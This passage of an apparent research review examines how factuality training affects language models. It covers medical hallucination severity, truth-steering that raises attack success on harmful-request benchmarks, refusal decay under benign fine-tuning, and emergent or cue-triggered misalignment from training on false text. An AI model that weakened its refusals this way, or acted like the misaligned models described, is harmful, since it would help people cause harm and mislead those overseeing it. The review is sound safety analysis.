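Most of the evidence on harm comes from medicine. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five language models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained at least one hallucination, but only 13.0% contained one that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed description of a nonexistent protocol. The most common fault by far was a reference that the researchers could not verify.

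The models also differed less in how often they made clinically serious errors. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of answers contained some hallucination, but only 10% to 16% contained a clinically serious one, and no two models clearly differed on that measure. Training a model not to invent references could therefore greatly reduce its overall rate with little benefit to patients. Neither rate describes everyday use, because 45 of the questions deliberately mentioned something fictitious. The researchers also decided for themselves which errors counted as serious.

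The training losses ignore severity too. Unlikelihood loss penalises a wrong dose and a wrong publication year equally if the model assigns them the same probability. A developer could give dangerous errors more weight, but reliable severity labels would be hard to get. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), seven annotators with medical expertise marked errors in answers about 20 published cases. Their agreement, on an index from 0 to 1, averaged 0.35 on how risky an error was and 0.27 on its type.

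One annotator objected mainly that the model's timeline of a case left out stomach surgery from six years earlier, which mattered for the diagnosis. Token-level labels apply only to words in the output, so they can't mark omissions, and training that makes a model less informative could make omissions more common.

Fine-tuning on medical text doesn't reliably reduce hallucination either. On a medical benchmark, Kim and colleagues found hallucination rates of around 60% for the medical models PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, and much lower rates for general models such as o3-mini. The general models were much newer, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compares models of equal size that answer questions about medical images. The general models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL did better than the medical models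 LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, respectively, on every type of image. On *MedVH*, another benchmark for models that answer questions about medical images, medical models also hallucinated more than general ones, even though they scored higher on standard medical tasks.

These comparisons are imperfect because MedGemma builds on Google's Gemma rather than Qwen, and because the developers of these models were adding medical knowledge, not training against false statements. But the results show that a model can gain expertise in a field and hallucinate more in it.

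Other kinds of training have made models' answers less harmful in the judgment of human raters. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), raters considered 29.7% of the answers from Google's Flan-PaLM potentially harmful. Instruction prompt tuning, which trains a short prompt without changing the model's weights, lowered their estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm. Studies of factuality training rarely include human ratings of harm.

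### Steering a model towards true answers

No study of token-level or contrastive training for factuality seems to have directly measured refusals of harmful requests. The closest evidence comes from *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025), which made models more truthful by other methods and then checked their refusals.

The first experiments tested two existing methods that adjust a finished model as it writes. ITI strengthens the attention heads (parallel units in an attention layer) that seem to support true answers. TruthX moves the model's hidden states along a learned "truthful" direction. Both methods improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on TruthfulQA, but they also raised its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

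For a third test, the researchers trained a rank-1 LoRA update on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. An update of rank 1 pushes the hidden state along a single direction, here towards false answers. Reversing its sign pushes the model away from them, and a multiplier sets the strength:

| Strength of the push away from false answers | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
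|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At a moderate strength of 2, the gain of 1.2 points on TruthfulQA amounts to at most ten of its 817 questions and could be chance. The model also gave about seven more unsafe answers out of 500 on AdvBench. Accuracy rose clearly only from a strength of 3, where the model already answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests. No setting in the table therefore combines a substantial gain in accuracy with intact refusals, though one might exist between 2 and 3.

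Strong steering may also damage the model. Some of the unsafe answers begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm'd be happy to help", which suggests that steering disrupted the opening words, where a refusal would normally start. The researchers don't compare their direction with a random one of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect has to do with truth.

Some of the apparent truthfulness may just be a greater readiness to answer. In one example from Mahmoud and colleagues, the safety-trained model refuses a loaded question about race and crime. The "truthful" response gives crime rates for six groups, but the figures are probably invented, since all six end in 44.6 or 44.9.

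### Attention heads that serve both purposes

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by overlap, arguing that some attention heads contribute both to false answers and to refusals. To find the heads behind false answers, they switched off one head at a time and calculated

$$C_h = \log\frac{P(y_{\text{wrong}})}{P_{-h}(y_{\text{wrong}})} - \log\frac{P(y_{\text{right}})}{P_{-h}(y_{\text{right}})},$$

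where $P$ is the probability that the full model gives an answer and $P_{-h}$ the probability without head $h$. A positive score means that the head favours the wrong answer. For example, if switching off a head lowers the probability of "1905" from 60% to 30% and leaves "1903" unchanged, the score is ln 2, or 0.69.

Applying the same calculation to refusals and harmful answers identified the heads that support refusing. The two groups overlapped noticeably, and steering towards truth weakened both. Disabling 20 of the shared heads in the original model raised its attack success rate considerably.

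That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose those heads partly for their role in refusals. Disabling them should therefore weaken refusals whether or not they also produce false answers. A better test would steer the model towards truth while holding the shared heads fixed, then check whether accuracy still improved and refusals persisted.

Their remedy is for fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, separates the features tied to refusals from those tied to false answers. Training then removes from each gradient $g$ the part that lies in the space $S$ spanned by the refusal features:

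$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g).$$

If the gradient is (3, 4) and refusal lies along the first axis, the update drops the refusal component and uses (0, 4). The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on common-sense questions, both with and without added harmful examples equal to 10% of the original data. The last two columns give attack success on AdvBench and StrongReject.

| Training | Common-sense accuracy (harmless data) | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, harmful examples added |
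|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% / 0.3% | – |
| LoRA | 80.8% | 2.9% / 1.0% | 55.2% / 57.5% |
| Protecting random features | 81.9% | 3.1% / 0.6% | 40.0% / 23.0% |
| Protecting refusal features | 82.7% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 1.9% |

LoRA did little damage when the data was harmless, so the remedy had little to fix. The remedy made a large difference when the data contained harmful examples, and the comparison with random features shows that the choice of features matters. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also rose slightly with the remedy, from 34.8% to 36.5%, while LoRA alone lowered it to 33.2%.

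But the researchers didn't combine the remedy with ITI, TruthX or their own steering, so they haven't shown that it removes the trade-off with truthfulness. They tested steering and general fine-tuning but none of the token-level losses. Of the methods covered here, TOPL is probably the most similar to steering because it trains the middle layers to separate supported from unsupported tokens, so it is a good candidate for the first direct test of how a token-level loss affects refusals.

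### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Factuality training could also weaken refusals simply because it is fine-tuning. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

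The type of data made the biggest difference. LoRA training on the Alpaca instructions weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly had little effect. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instruction data, and at most 1.4% after training on the mathematics or medical questions. Training all the weights on instruction data weakened refusals more, with compliance of up to 84%. Mathematics training did weaken refusals in OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

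This pattern fits the small effect that common-sense questions had in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. It also suggests that training on short factual questions is less risky than training on long answers to general instructions, which methods such as NOVA and PRISM use. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps, so a short run offers limited protection.

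Fine-tuning seems to leave the models' ability to recognize harmful requests intact but weaken its link to the answer. Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the gap between the two groups was 97% to 113% of its original size in every version. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap shrank to a median of 38% in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

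A safety test of a token-level method would need a baseline trained with SFT on the same data, to separate the effects of the new loss from damage that any fine-tuning on that data would cause. DPO adds another risk. Razin and colleagues found that using it to train a model to prefer one refusal over another can make the model refuse less often.

### When false text becomes the target

Methods in this field involve a lot of false text, including passages with planted errors, rejected answers and altered copies of true sentences. Training normally makes the model less likely to produce this text. But if a labelling mistake or a mixed-up file causes the model to be trained to produce it, the damage can extend well beyond the facts involved.

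In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, then asked the trained models unrelated questions. After training on wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned (broadly harmful or unethical) responses rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. The less the original model treated the answers as true, the more misaligned it became after training on them.

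The worst answers were absurd, such as one from a smaller model that put the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico. A milder one put it in Madrid. Dating Curie's physics prize to 1905 is an even milder error, so most planted errors probably carry less risk.

However, plausible errors are not always safer. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because it excluded absurd answers, which models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more often. The result also may not apply to errors such as a wrong year, which are not harmful in the way bad advice is.

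In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false version of a news event at a time. They generated one dataset by telling a model to assert the false version, and the other by describing a world in which it was true. For 11 of 12 events, the second dataset caused less misalignment. With the first dataset, misalignment was higher when the trained model still represented the true version more strongly (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one outlier). They suspect that the misalignment comes from training a model to state what it doesn't believe.

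If so, incorrect labels could also be a risk in factuality training. When a checker marks a true statement as false, training on that label makes the model less likely to generate a statement consistent with its own knowledge, and general preference data sometimes labels the false answer as preferred. But the experiments used only SFT with LoRA. Nobody has tested whether a penalty on a true word, or a DPO pair with its answers reversed, has a similar effect.

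The amount of false text matters too. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in models trained on health advice once a quarter of the examples were subtly wrong. A model feature that they associate with toxic characters became more active when 5% were wrong. They also found that rewarding incorrect answers in reinforcement learning could cause misalignment, so a checker that consistently rewarded false claims might also cause it.

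About 120 examples of correct code almost eliminated the misalignment that Wang and colleagues had caused by training GPT-4o on insecure code. But according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), later training on harmless data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. The paper's models behaved well on TruthfulQA and simple questions, then misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training data. A good TruthfulQA score, which many factuality studies report, therefore doesn't rule out this kind of misalignment.

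Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that, across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the misbehaviour was generally worse on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The format of the training data also made a large difference. These results suggest that a developer who suspects that false biographies slipped into a training set should include requests for biographies in the safety tests.

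Screening the data is unlikely to catch such a mistake. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-news dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, but both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The false text does not look dangerous, so developers have to rely on accurate records of which version is true.

### Spotting the errors that remain

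One common warning sign of a hallucination is that the model answers differently each time. Semantic entropy measures this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating

$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. If ten answers date Curie's physics prize to 1905 five times, 1904 three times and 1906 twice, the entropy is 1.49 bits. If all ten give 1905, it is zero, and the error looks just like a well-known fact.

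Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama-3-8B gave the same answer ten times in about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. To make such errors easier to detect, they trained models to vary their wording. For SFT, they paired each question with several paraphrases of the correct answer. For DPO, they trained the model to prefer a list of varied paraphrases to a list of near-copies.

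The table gives results on TriviaQA. The first number is the AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a correct one, and the second is the model's accuracy.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 / 66.3% | 0.778 / 69.3% | 0.732 / 58.8% |
| Standard SFT | 0.748 / 62.0% | 0.775 / 55.5% | 0.803 / 48.0% |
| SFT on paraphrases | 0.770 / 62.8% | 0.807 / 60.8% | 0.805 / 51.8% |
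| DPO on paraphrases | 0.761 / 69.0% | 0.816 / 69.5% | 0.807 / 58.8% |

DPO on paraphrases improved hallucination detection for all three models without reducing accuracy. SFT on paraphrases also improved detection but made the models less accurate on TriviaQA. On two other question sets, with the detector set to leave 80% of correct answers unflagged, SFT on paraphrases reduced the share of hallucinations the detector missed from 33.7% to 19.0% on one set and from 30.3% to 22.4% on the other.

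Standard SFT did not generally make errors harder to detect. Across three models and three datasets, the AUROC rose in eight of nine cases and fell by only 0.003 in the ninth. But AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. Llama's AUROC barely changed on TriviaQA, while its share of wrong answers rose from 31% to 45%, so a detector that missed the same fraction of errors would let more of them reach users.

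Li and colleagues did not test training for factuality, which could make detection easier or harder. Methods that reward agreement between a model's own answers, such as the confidence-score version of FactTune, are a concern because, if the model usually gives the wrong year, they reward it for giving that year more consistently.

Detection could also get worse because training first removes the errors that are easiest to detect. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 70 vary from one sample to the next and 30 are always the same, and a detector based on semantic entropy catches only the varying ones. If training eliminates 50 of the varying errors, the model makes half as many errors, but the detector misses 60% of them instead of 30%.
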